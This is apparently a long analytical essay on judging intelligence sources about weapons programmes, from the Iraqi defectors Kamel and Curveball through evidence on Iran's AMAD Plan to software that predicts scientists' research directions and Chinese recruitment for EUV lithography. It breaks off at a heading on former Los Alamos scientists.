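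Kamel was more informative about what remained in Iraq. "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed," he told them, and said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He also said Iraq had kept blueprints, missile moulds and two Russian launchers, which the Special Guards were hiding in the same place as computer disks on the nuclear programme.

The interview had weak points. Kamel first said Iraq had destroyed its germ weapons after the inspections began, then said it had done so before the inspectors came. He also denied that Iraq had started a crash programme in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel, although the Iraqi government had told the IAEA that it had.

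Kamel was nevertheless right on the main point. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam had ordered him to destroy the germ weapons in 1991, and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in the same year. According to the WMD Commission, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of these decisions. Kamel was one of the few people who knew, and he had told Western governments.

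### How his statement on destruction dropped out

Governments kept using the rest of what Kamel had said. In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that the latest UN reports took account of useful information from him (Hansard, 1995). His defection also brought out details about VX, a nerve agent, that shaped American assessments for years. Democracy Now! reports that Bush cited Kamel when making the case against Iraq in October 2002, as did his secretary of state, Colin Powell, in February 2003. The public learned only in early 2003, when Newsweek and the BBC obtained the interview note, that Kamel had also said the weapons had been destroyed.

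Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons was easy to dismiss. Iraqi documents supported his account of past production, but one of his questioners in Amman objected that inspectors could find no trace of the destruction. His statement also matched the claims of a government that had lied to inspectors for four years, and the hidden blueprints and launchers suggested that Iraq meant to make weapons again. In 1998 American tests found traces of VX on fragments of an old Iraqi warhead, and inspectors saw an air force document suggesting that Iraq had used fewer chemical munitions against Iran than they had thought. Analysts took both as signs that Iraq was still concealing part of its chemical programme, although they concerned events before 1991.

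Kamel's denial that Iraq still had the weapons was stronger evidence than another accusation would have been, because he had a motive to say the opposite. He told the inspectors that he would work publicly against the regime, and a defector who wants to bring down a government has a strong reason to exaggerate its weapons. If Iraq had still had them, he would probably not have said they were gone. He also had some self-interest in the denial, since it made him the man who had disarmed Iraq, and that was a reason to question him again. But he returned to Iraq in February 1996 and died in a gunfight within days.

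### Curveball's journey from Munich to the United Nations

In November 1999 an Iraqi arrived in Munich and asked for political asylum. American intelligence later gave him the code name Curveball. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) identifies him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, following CBS News. He told German intelligence that he was a chemical engineer and that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile plants. He said that one plant had begun production as early as 1997, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers.

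This story reached the CIA third-hand. Curveball spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans wrote down what he said in German, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) translated that into English. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA sent out almost 100 reports from him. The Germans refused to let American intelligence question him, saying he would not talk to Americans and did not speak English.

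None of the American agencies established who he was. The DIA's human intelligence service thought that judging his credibility was up to the analysts who read the reports. The CIA's weapons analysts could tell that the machinery he described was technically plausible and fitted what they already believed. The WMD Commission points out that such a check cannot show whether a source had the access he claims.

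Official confidence in the germ weapons rose steadily after Curveball appeared. The table uses the documents that the commission quotes.

| Date | American assessment |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Iraq was "probably continuing work" on germ weapons |
| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source" suggested production, but analysts could not confirm it |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
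| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq can make agents in mobile units, CIA director George Tenet told senators |
| October 2002 | "High confidence" that Iraq has biological weapons |

The last three assessments came after the DIA had sent out the last report. The Los Angeles Times found that Bush and his aides issued increasingly dire warnings even though Curveball's information had not changed in two years.

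Warnings about Curveball had meanwhile accumulated. In May 2000 an American defense official attended a medical examination to test whether Curveball had been exposed to a germ agent. The result was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball had a hangover and spoke excellent English. In early 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his account, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

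In December 2002, Margaret Henoch, a manager in the CIA division that dealt with the Germans, argued that nobody had vetted Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, accurate and confirmed. HeraldNet's *A folly to avoid repeating* retells an exchange from Bob Drogin's book *Curveball* in which the analyst says she had validated much of the information on the internet, and Henoch answers that Curveball got it there too.

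The analyst's view prevailed. A CIA memorandum written the next day listed reasons for trusting Curveball, including that American contractors had replicated his design and that it worked. Leitenberg later investigated this claim and concluded that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings (Aftergood 2006, *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*).

On 5 February 2003 Powell told the UN Security Council that an eyewitness had described the mobile plants and that other sources had corroborated the account. He had spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful material from the speech. On 27 January the CIA's station in Germany had cabled that nobody had been able to verify the eyewitness's information. Tyler Drumheller, Henoch's superior, says that he warned Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, before the speech and raised the problem with Tenet by telephone the night before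 it. McLaughlin and Tenet both deny this. The WMD Commission was confident that the doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but found no evidence that CIA leaders passed them on to Powell.

After the invasion, Curveball helped to confirm his own story. American troops found two trailers, and he said from photographs that some components resembled those in the mobile plants he had described. In May 2003 the CIA cited them as evidence of a hidden programme. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

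Ordinary background checks then discredited his story. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed his office started the secret project. The supposed designers of the plants did not know who he was. In January 2004, travel records confirmed that he had been abroad at the time of the accident he claimed to have witnessed.

The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. It sees this as evidence against the commission's finding that political pressure had not distorted the intelligence. The removals suggest that doubting Curveball could damage an analyst's career, but they do not show that the White House interfered.

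### The Iraqi National Congress and Khidir Hamza

The Iraqi National Congress (INC) was an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam. It brought the DIA a defector who said Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile germ laboratories. The DIA questioned him in February 2002. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon judged him a fabricator, and in May the DIA issued a notice saying so.

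But the DIA did not withdraw his original report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember that the report was false. By July they were using it again. It went into the national intelligence estimate of October 2002 and into Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings held to check the speech, but did not realise that the passage under discussion came from the same defector.

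A second INC source, identified in the estimate only as a "defector", reported that Iraq might be building a new nuclear facility. The CIA later concluded that the INC had been directing him. The WMD Commission nevertheless reports that the two men had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments, and that investigators found no link between the INC and Curveball.

"Negligible" fairly describes how much new information they supplied, but it understates how much the mobile laboratory report helped the argument. The October estimate attributed its judgement on mobile laboratories to several sources, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and three other people one each. One of these three was the INC's fabricator, and another, also an asylum seeker, retracted his story in October 2003. Without those two, the estimate would have had to rely openly on Curveball and one other report.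 The INC may also have mattered more outside the intelligence agencies. Ferguson (2023) argues that the public case for war grew partly from a foreign disinformation campaign, which is compatible with a small effect on secret estimates.

Khidir Hamza had worked in Iraq's nuclear programme and became a well-known witness against it in the United States. Kamel, his former superior, called him "a professional liar" who had been useless at his job and always wanted promotion. That is one man's opinion, and the two had evidently not got on, but the same interview contains more substantial evidence. The IAEA's representative showed Kamel the first page of a letter, supposedly addressed to him, that had arrived by fax in April 1995. The representative connected the letter with Hamza. Kamel said it was a forgery full of mistakes, and the IAEA had reached the same conclusion. UNSCOM's note does not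 establish who forged it.

Hamza had certainly worked on the programme, unlike Curveball, but he had left Iraq before Kamel did and could not have seen what happened there afterwards. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991.

### Telling a witness from a fabricator

The table compares the four sources for whom the evidence is fullest.

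| Source | Direct access | What outsiders could check | Reason to mislead | Separate confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer of 1991 | Many calutron sites | Named sites, which inspectors could visit | Asylum | Equipment, then Iraq's admission |
| Kamel | Ran the weapons industries | Documents on production, but little on destruction | Hostility to Saddam, and his own reputation | Iraqi papers in 1995, the Iraq Survey Group after 2003 |
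| Curveball | None to the work he described | The layout of a site, his job and his travel | Asylum | None that held up |
| The INC's source on laboratories | None established | Very little | The INC wanted Saddam overthrown | None that held up |

The timing of what a source says is a better guide to his honesty than whether he wants asylum, because the engineer wanted asylum as much as Curveball did. Henoch noticed that Curveball was more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement, and that his reporting declined once he had permission to stay in Germany.

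Technical detail was a poor test too. The CIA's analysts trusted Curveball largely because he was so specific, but a fabricator can look up any detail that an analyst can find on the internet. A liar is about as likely as a witness to get such a detail right, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The engineer's report of calutrons was worth much more because it contradicted what most experts believed and explained an electricity supply that had puzzled the inspectors. Curveball's mobile laboratories matched what analysts already suspected, and a source who hopes to please his questioners has good reason to tell them such a story.

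The engineer's account was also easier to disprove. He described a fixed calutron plant, and one building at Tarmiya had a power supply of over 100 megawatts. Inspectors could have proved him wrong by finding an ordinary factory there. But if they failed to find a mobile laboratory, someone might have driven it away. The CIA even argued in a memorandum that UNSCOM's years of fruitless searches "indicate they are well hidden", treating a lack of evidence as evidence, as Earl Warren did about sabotage in 1942.

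Outsiders could test one of Curveball's descriptions before the war. He said that trailers drove in and out of a site called Djerf al-Naddaf by a particular route. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across that route. American analysts set this evidence aside, speculating that the wall might be a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive satellites. When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the six-foot wall. Two months later the agency withdrew everything he had reported.

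## Iran's nuclear scientists, and software that reads their papers

Unlike Curveball, many of the Iranians whom foreign governments suspected of nuclear weapons work had scientific careers that analysts could check. They taught at universities, published under their own names and spoke at conferences. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work on a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003. Iran confirmed much of what the inspectors knew about its institutes but denied that the institutes had ever worked on a bomb. The scientists' papers could not settle the matter, because the research in nearly all of them also had a civilian or conventional military use.

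### The Physics Research Centre

The earliest evidence came from orders for foreign equipment. In the late 1980s and early 1990s the Physics Research Centre, an institute in Tehran with ties to the Iranian military, placed these orders by telex, a network for typed messages. About 1,600 of the telexes later reached David Albright, an American analyst who founded the Institute for Science and International Security. In *The Physics Research Center Telexes*, Albright and Brannan conclude that the centre managed a secret military nuclear programme in parallel with the civilian one, and that its long-term aim was to prepare for making weapons.

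Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi headed the centre and also worked at Sharif University. Some of the centre's orders seem to have gone out under the university's name. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Telexes Whole Body Counters and the Physics Research Center* describes two enquiries about radiation-measuring equipment from late 1990. Both came from Sharif's telex number, but their message numbers followed the centre's own system. Dawn reported that Albright also had a 1991 letter in which the head of the university, Ali Akbar Salehi, vouched for the end user of some goods. According to Israel Hayom, a spokesman for Iran's mission to the United Nations told reporters that Salehi had never done anything illicit. In July 2015 Salehi, by then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, signed the agreement under which the IAEA was to resolve its questions about the past.

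Global Issues' *Misread Telexes Led Analysts to See Iran Nuclear Arms Programme* (2014) argues that intelligence agencies drew too much from these messages. All the goods that interested them had non-nuclear uses, and the agencies were alarmed by the telex number, which belonged to an institute with military contracts. The United States was unlikely to license exports to an Iranian military body, so the centre had a reason to disguise its purchases by buying through a university even if it only wanted to protect people from radiation. The telex numbers are therefore good evidence of the buyer's identity but only weak evidence of its purpose.

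Iran told the IAEA that the centre existed to prepare for the casualties of nuclear attacks and accidents, and to advise the defence ministry. That fits the radiation counters, but fits less well with the enquiries for goods suited to converting and enriching uranium.

Iran founded the centre in 1989 and says that its work stopped in 1998. According to Israel Defense's *Unmasking Iran's "Research Institute"*, the first article to expose the centre appeared in the autumn of 1997, and the telexes did not become public until 2012. Intelligence agencies had followed the telexes long before that.

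### Fakhrizadeh and the AMAD Plan

The fullest public account of what came next is an annex to the IAEA's (2011) November report on Iran. Several governments had told the inspectors that Iran folded the centre's activities into a programme called the AMAD Plan around the turn of the century, with Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as its executive officer. The programme worked on a uranium compound nicknamed green salt, on high explosives and their detonators, and on fitting a new spherical payload into the nose of the Shahab 3 missile. Most of this work seems to date from 2002 and 2003. In late 2003 senior officials ordered a halt. Staff stayed on to write up their results, and Iran then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces.

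Most of the details come from more than a thousand pages of reports, letters, drawings and videos that one government supplied and the IAEA learned of in 2005. Iran answered in May 2008 with a 117-page assessment, in which it acknowledged the names of some people, places and organisations but called the documents forgeries and said that anyone could have manipulated electronic files.

Iran confirmed that the names in the documents were real, but this proves little by itself, since a competent forger would also have used real names. The IAEA relied more on the quantity and complexity of the material, and on how well it agreed with information from over ten countries, including records of individuals' foreign travel. In 2015 inspectors visited two workshops and found that they matched the documents' description. The documents could still be forged, but only by someone who knew what the workshops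 looked like inside.

After the AMAD Plan ended, outsiders followed Fakhrizadeh's career. According to the IAEA, he first ran a successor organisation at the defence ministry, whose centres used university laboratories and students for their research. In mid-2008 he became head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology, and by February 2011 he led a new body, the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research. An analyst who followed only institutions could easily have lost track as the names changed.

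Tracking Fakhrizadeh had the opposite weakness, because a manager who keeps his old staff together looks much the same from outside whether he is building a weapon, preserving the skills to build one later or doing ordinary military research. In 2011 the IAEA said that some weapons-relevant activities might still be going on. In 2015 it judged that the activities after 2003 had not been part of a coordinated effort. It also reported "no credible indications" of any after 2009, in a passage reproduced in The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*. Fakhrizadeh ran his new organisation until at least 2011, so his leading an institute was not a reliable sign that weapons work continued there.

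In 2018 Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented documents that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse, and told his audience to remember Fakhrizadeh's name. Fakhrizadeh was shot dead on a road outside Tehran in November 2020, and Iran blamed Israel.

### How inspectors used the scientists' papers

Iranian scientists kept publishing, whereas the American fission physicists had stopped. The private researcher Mark Gorwitz compiled a bibliography of Iranian research from open sources, covering nuclear physics, reactor safety, isotope separation and other subjects. Aftergood (2008), in *Iranian Nuclear Science Research*, took it as a measure of how much Iranians were publishing. Because the papers kept appearing, the IAEA had to work from what they contained. It drew on four main groups.

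| Published work | Use in a nuclear weapon | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Two Iranian conference papers of 2005 on fast detonators | Setting off explosives around a core at the same instant | Safer handling of explosives, oil and gas wells |
| A foreign expert's publications on a chamber for explosions | Testing how explosives compress a core | Making tiny industrial diamonds |
| University papers on how neutrons move through materials | Modelling a chain reaction in a core | Reactor physics |
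| Papers on modelling detonations and shaped charges | Modelling an implosion | Armour-piercing and other conventional munitions |

The detonator papers show that a publication's value as evidence can change after it appears. Their two authors were affiliated with Malek Ashtar University and an air defence company, and Iran gave the inspectors a copy of one paper in 2008. In 2011 the IAEA said that such detonators had few non-nuclear uses. Iran later said it had developed them to prevent accidents with explosives. The five accidents it first listed did not fit the dates of the work, and at least one of the six on a second list did not seem to involve a detonator. But by 2015 the IAEA acknowledged that civilian and conventional military use of these detonators was growing. As a technology gains ordinary users, a paper about it becomes weaker evidence of a weapons project, even if the paper's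 authors really were working on a bomb.

The foreign expert was Danilenko, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011). He had worked at VNIITF, a Soviet nuclear weapons institute, then moved to Kiev and founded a company that made nanodiamonds, which form when explosives detonate in a closed vessel. By the mid-1990s he was short of money and offered his services to the Iranian embassy. Shahmoradi contacted him at the end of 1995. Danilenko was in Iran from about 1996 until 2001 or 2002 and lectured there on the physics of explosions, though Iran says his work concerned only nanodiamonds.

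Governments had told the IAEA that in 2000 Iran installed a large steel cylinder for explosive tests at Parchin, a military complex. The IAEA used other evidence, including one of Danilenko's publications, to confirm when the cylinder had been built, its dimensions, and that it could contain the blast of up to 70 kilograms of explosives. That was enough for the kind of implosion experiment the inspectors suspected, but the cylinder would also have suited a maker of nanodiamonds.

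Only a visit to the building could have decided between the two, and the inspectors got in too late. They had been to Parchin twice in 2005, but none of the areas they chose from satellite images included that building. They asked for access to it in February 2012. By the time they got in, in September 2015, Iran had demolished five other structures nearby and scraped the ground over a wide area, and the cylinder was gone. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The inspectors' samples contained no trace of such chemicals, and the IAEA rejected that explanation but did not establish what the building had been for.

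In 2011 the IAEA noted that groups at Shahid Beheshti and Amir Kabir universities had published papers on neutrons over the previous decade. Such work is common in reactor physics, and Iran had a power reactor operating at Bushehr. But the inspectors had another reason to notice Shahid Beheshti, because one government had told them that in 2005 an official in Fakhrizadeh's organisation asked the university for help with calculations about a uranium sphere compressed by explosives.

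In October 2014 Iran explained that the papers all grew out of the work of one person, who had written a doctoral thesis on the subject. It showed the inspectors the thesis the following April. This reasonably explained the number of papers, and it made them closer to one piece of evidence than to several. The inspectors compared the published papers with the secret studies that governments had passed to them, and found matching passages of text and some of the same dimensions and other parameters.

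People often reuse their own wording, so we would expect these matches if the same scientists wrote both. But they would also appear if somebody had padded forged studies with text from real papers. The comparison therefore linked the papers to the intelligence but didn't show which came first. The IAEA's overall judgment was that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, but that the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. Iran said it had never modelled a nuclear explosive. It declined to discuss its modelling of explosives because that involved conventional military work.

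Iran's Tasnim news agency reported in *IAEA Releases Report on PMD in Iran's Nuclear Program* that the inspectors' final assessment found no credible indications of suspicious work, but this was true only of the years after 2009. Iran Watch complained in *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* that on most of the twelve issues the IAEA had merely repeated its evidence from 2011. That criticism is fair. Publications had raised good questions, but four years later the answers still depended on documents from foreign governments and on what Iran was willing to show.

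### Shahram Amiri and the CIA

In December 2007 the Los Angeles Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that the CIA had also been trying since 2005 to persuade Iranians in the nuclear programme to defect. Only a handful had defected, and none of them could describe the programme as a whole.

Shahram Amiri, the best-known case, was a researcher at Malek Ashtar, the university that Fakhrizadeh headed. He vanished in 2009 while on pilgrimage in Saudi Arabia. A year later he appeared in online videos from the United States. In one he said American and Saudi agents had kidnapped him, and in another he said he had come freely to study. In July 2010 he went to the Iranian interests office in Washington and flew home, where officials received him as a victim of abduction. In August 2016 Iran confirmed it had executed him for giving secrets to the United States.

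Those movements are well documented, but the more important claims come from unnamed American officials. They told reporters that Amiri had spied from inside Iran for years before he left, that the CIA had promised him about $5 million, and that he went back because he missed his family. Iran once claimed that he had been its own double agent, which is hard to reconcile with hanging him. Nobody has published what he told the CIA, so outsiders cannot judge whether he changed its view of the programme. The case does show a limit to defection by scientists who leave families at home, since their government can still reach their relatives.

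### New reports and the killings of 2025

Iranian computer modelling came under suspicion again in 2024. That June the news site Axios reported that American and Israeli intelligence agencies were studying new information about modelling by Iranian scientists that could be used for weapons research. Its sources were unnamed officials, who were unsure of the work's purpose. In September the Institute for Science and International Security published *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, a study by Gorwitz, Albright and a colleague. In Section T of the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran promised, among other things, not to model nuclear explosives on computers.

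In February 2025 the New York Times reported, again from unnamed officials, that a secret team of Iranian scientists was looking for a quicker way to make a cruder weapon if the leadership asked for one. That August the Financial Times reported that an Iranian delegation including nuclear scientists had traveled to Russia a year earlier and visited institutes with expertise useful in weapons research. The paper had letters and travel documents for the trip, but could only infer what the delegation wanted. Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons, and in March 2025 the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that her agencies did not believe Iran was building one. All these reports could be accurate, because scientists can study how to build a bomb faster without having an order to build it.

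In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran and, by Israel's count, killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. They included Fereydoon Abbasi, a former head of the atomic energy organisation who had survived an assassination attempt in 2010, and Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, a physicist and university president. Others had taught nuclear engineering at Shahid Beheshti University, where some of the neutron papers came from.

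The killings show whom Israel believed to be important, but they do not confirm what those people were doing. An analyst who treated the list of the dead as proof that a given department had worked on weapons would only be repeating Israel's judgement. The killings have also made scientists' later behaviour harder to interpret, because an Iranian reactor engineer with no connection to weapons now has an excellent reason to stop publishing, avoid conferences and keep his workplace secret.

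### Mapping who knows what

The IAEA's inspectors searched the literature for particular subjects and people, much as Rudolf Peierls had gone through German lecture lists by hand. Researchers have since tried to write software that does this for entire fields.

*Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment* (Kas, Khadka and colleagues, 2012) builds co-author networks and scores papers for their relevance to weapons. Such analysis can identify a country's important research groups and indicate how much expertise the country has in a given technology. A high relevance score is ambiguous in the same way as the neutron papers, because it identifies people who could contribute to a weapon, and most of them will be reactor physicists who never do.

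Much of the later work comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. In *NukeLM* (2021), Burke, Pazdernik and colleagues took a language model trained on general English, trained it further on technical text, and then taught it to sort papers. The extra training made it better at recognising nuclear papers, which helps an analyst decide what to read first. *Dynamic Network Analysis of Nuclear Science Literature for Research Influence Assessment* (Chatterjee, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) used 33,517 nuclear papers from 2000 to 2019 to find the most influential authors on each topic as the field changed.

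All of these tools describe research that has already been published, but a government that wants to prevent a weapons programme would like to know what a group of scientists will work on next.

### Predicting an author's next subject

Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning based Bayesian Goal Inference Method for Early Nuclear Proliferation*, borrowed an idea from software that guesses a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. They treated a scientist's career as a route through a map of research topics and asked whether the early part would reveal where it ended.

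As a test, they chose OPAL, an Australian research reactor that makes medical isotopes and neutron beams. The destination was a 2008 paper on the reactor's cooling engineering. It had nine authors, five of whom had earlier papers in Scopus, a large database of scientific literature.

1. The researchers collected 278 papers by those five people and 28,918 by their co-authors, 29,196 in all.
2. Software sorted the words in the titles and abstracts of 270 of the five authors' papers into ten topics. Every paper then received ten numbers for how strongly it featured each topic.
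3. They divided the range of each number into five intervals, which turned the map into a grid. Papers occupied 603 of its cells. Each time an author published in a new cell, that counted as one step, and the researchers recorded how many years it had taken.
4. They picked four cells as possible destinations. One contained the OPAL paper, and the other three were arbitrary choices on different topics. Between 14 and 18 other authors had ended up in each.
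5. From these 63 careers the software worked out which cells and moves were typical of people bound for each destination. This is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a program rewards and lets it find good behaviour, while the inverse method starts from behaviour and infers what rewards would explain it.
6. Finally, the software followed the last 14 steps of each of the five authors towards the OPAL paper and estimated after every step which of the four destinations was most likely.

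The estimate in the last stage depends on how much each step helped. If an author had a 10% chance of reaching the OPAL cell from the old position and has a 20% chance from the new one, the step counts in favour of OPAL by a factor of two. The software combines this factor with how often earlier authors had gone from the old cell to OPAL, and converts the result into a score for the step. The probability of a destination is then:

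its scores for all steps so far ÷ the scores of all four destinations for the same steps

The method adds the scores, whereas Zlotnick's rule multiplies likelihood ratios. One revealing step therefore shifts the estimate less than it would under Zlotnick's rule, and the effects of several steps in a row do not compound.

For three of the five authors, the software ranked the OPAL cell as the most likely destination after the first or second step and at every step after that, at least 11 steps before they reached it. For another, it ranked a wrong cell first for eight steps, switched between OPAL and a different wrong cell for two more, and then stayed on OPAL. For the last author, it ranked a wrong cell first until nearly the end. At step 13 OPAL was ahead by 0.0008, effectively a tie. The researchers summarise these results as 60% correct after two steps and 80% after eleven.

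### What the Australian test could not measure

Random guessing among four destinations would get at least three of the five authors right about one time in ten. The result is encouraging but could be luck, particularly since the five are not independent trials: they wrote a paper together and probably had overlapping careers.

The bigger problem is that the software had no "none of these" option. The four probabilities always add up to one, so a scientist moving toward some fifth subject would still have been assigned a most likely destination from the list. Every author in the test did reach the OPAL cell, so the researchers could measure how often the method missed or delayed a correct answer, but not how often it would wrongly flag people who were going somewhere else.

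As with the silent institutes, false alarms matter more than missed cases. If 20 of 20,000 nuclear scientists were moving into secret weapons work, software that caught 60% of them early would find 12. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, those 12 would be on a list of roughly 212 names, which would be a useful start for an intelligence service. With a rate of 10%, the list would have about 2,000 names and would be too long to be a useful start.

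Hindsight also helped the researchers, who built their map of topics from the papers of the same people they meant to test. They had found those people by starting from the finished reactor and working backwards, which nobody looking for an unknown project could do. The reactor first ran in August 2006, and the OPAL paper came out about two years later, so the method anticipated a publication about the reactor, not the reactor itself. Eleven steps also don't correspond to a fixed amount of warning, since one author had taken 14 steps to reach the paper and another had taken 78.

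Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2024), in *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications*, present the same collection of records as a proof of concept. They hope to infer the intentions of organisations and countries as well as individuals, and suggest using the method to decide which activities deserve a closer look. That is a sensible limit on its use. But OPAL was an open civilian project whose staff had good reason to publish, whereas in a secret project a censor would remove the last steps before the destination.

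### Too few known cases

Software of this kind learns from examples, but very few scientists are confirmed to have published openly while working secretly on a bomb. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of them built their first ones before digital databases existed. Iran should supply some of the best modern cases, but it denies that the AMAD Plan existed, and the IAEA's evidence about who did what came largely from governments with secret sources. A researcher who trained the software on those governments' lists of suspects would teach it to find people who resemble existing suspects. Any projects that hide their staff in a different way would be missing from the examples because nobody has caught them.

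The results of software that searches trade records can be compared with outside decisions, such as export control listings, but nobody publishes a similar list of physicists who have joined a weapons programme. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes how a non-profit group and a data-analysis organisation applied machine learning to more than four million trade records and found 50 new leads on risky nuclear trade. During the two-year project, the US government added at least ten entities identified in this way to an export control list. A listing does not prove guilt, and the leads may have influenced the government's decisions.

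Even good software might have fewer people to find in future. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that a weapon can be designed and assembled in small laboratories, and argue that AI may soon replace some of the skilled staff this work has needed. They also cite a more sceptical view, that states often struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes. If Allison and Herzog are right, a few trusted engineers who had never published a paper could use a capable AI model to do the kind of calculations that Iranian physicists wrote papers about. Their government would still need plants, materials and a larger workforce to produce the uranium or plutonium.

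## Recruitment as the clue: Chinese state projects and foreign-trained experts

Recruitment can point to work that has barely begun, before there are results to publish, because an organisation has to find the skills it lacks before it can build anything. Two Chinese cases show how much outsiders can learn from hiring. One is a secret effort to build the machine that prints the most advanced computer chips. The other is the return to China of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designs nuclear warheads.

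### The machine in Shenzhen

Makers of the most advanced chips print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines, at around $250 million each. Lasers strike molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn it into plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius, and mirrors that take months to make focus the light the plasma gives off. The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to keep the machines out of China, and ASML says no Chinese customer has ever bought one.

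Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret Chinese project to make advanced chips without foreign equipment, with a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The report relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the work, who compared it to the Manhattan Project. The project is industrial and is not itself a weapon, though weapons use advanced chips, as do phones and AI systems.

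The team finished the prototype in early 2025. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but by December it had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The main obstacle was the optics, because the researchers had struggled to get systems comparable to those the German company Carl Zeiss makes for ASML.

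Former ASML engineers built the machine. They included recently retired Chinese-born specialists, who had sensitive knowledge but fewer professional constraints than current staff. Another recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology and now led a team at an optics institute in Shanghai. Reuters mentions ASML's suppliers only as sources of parts, not recruits. The project bought these parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the real buyer.

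Government policy documents offered chip experts from abroad signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000), with some starting as high as 5 million (about $700,000), plus help with buying a home. One engineer was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. At the site, he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. Around 100 recent graduates took lithography components apart and put them back together while a camera filmed each desk.

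Reuters' sources thought that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that having a machine can speed up learning about its parts, but cannot transfer the experience of making thousands of processes work together, or the ability to maintain them. If they are right, China would still need the engineers even if it had the machine. Gilli and colleagues were writing after American officials told ASML in June 2026 that one of its EUV machines might be operating in China. The company denied this, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, and by late July nobody had published any evidence.

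By the autumn of 2026 China was openly promoting its progress. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was sceptical about how close it had come to ASML. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, a 15-watt light source that a Chinese company had demonstrated was years away from viability.

### What the job offers gave away

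The recruitment drive began in 2019, about six years before outsiders described the prototype, which had by then existed for less than a year. Outsiders could see the hiring earlier. Recruiters from Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of the work, had been approaching ASML employees since at least 2020. In August 2023 a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2023) described a talent programme called Qiming. Reporters had traced it through policy documents, online job advertisements and a person with direct knowledge. Tech Wire Asia's *Chip war*, citing the same investigation, adds that Qiming recruited in "classified" areas such as semiconductors. The typical signing bonus was again 3 million to 5 million yuan.

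Recruitment can show which skill a project lacks before there is a machine to photograph or a result to publish. The clearest example in this case came late, in March 2025, when the Changchun institute that had fitted EUV light into the prototype's optical system advertised for lithography researchers with doctorates. It offered "uncapped" salaries and up to 5 million yuan in grants and subsidies. According to one of Reuters' sources, the optics still needed significant refinement, so the institute was short of the people it was advertising for. A reader of the advertisement could have guessed at this shortage nine months before Reuters published its report.

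The same reader could not have worked out that a prototype existed. China said openly that it wanted to make its own chips, and ordinary chip companies wanted the same specialists. The country would probably have recruited them with or without a secret laboratory in Shenzhen, so the hiring was only weak evidence of one. Insiders had to supply the location, the state of the machine and the false names.

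The hiring was more useful for showing whom to follow. Lin's team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, so anyone who knew where he had gone could look up what he was working on. ASML was well placed to notice such moves, but European privacy laws limit how far it can track former employees. Retired engineers are even harder to follow, because they have no employer to notice their absence.

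### The scientists who had worked at Los Alamos

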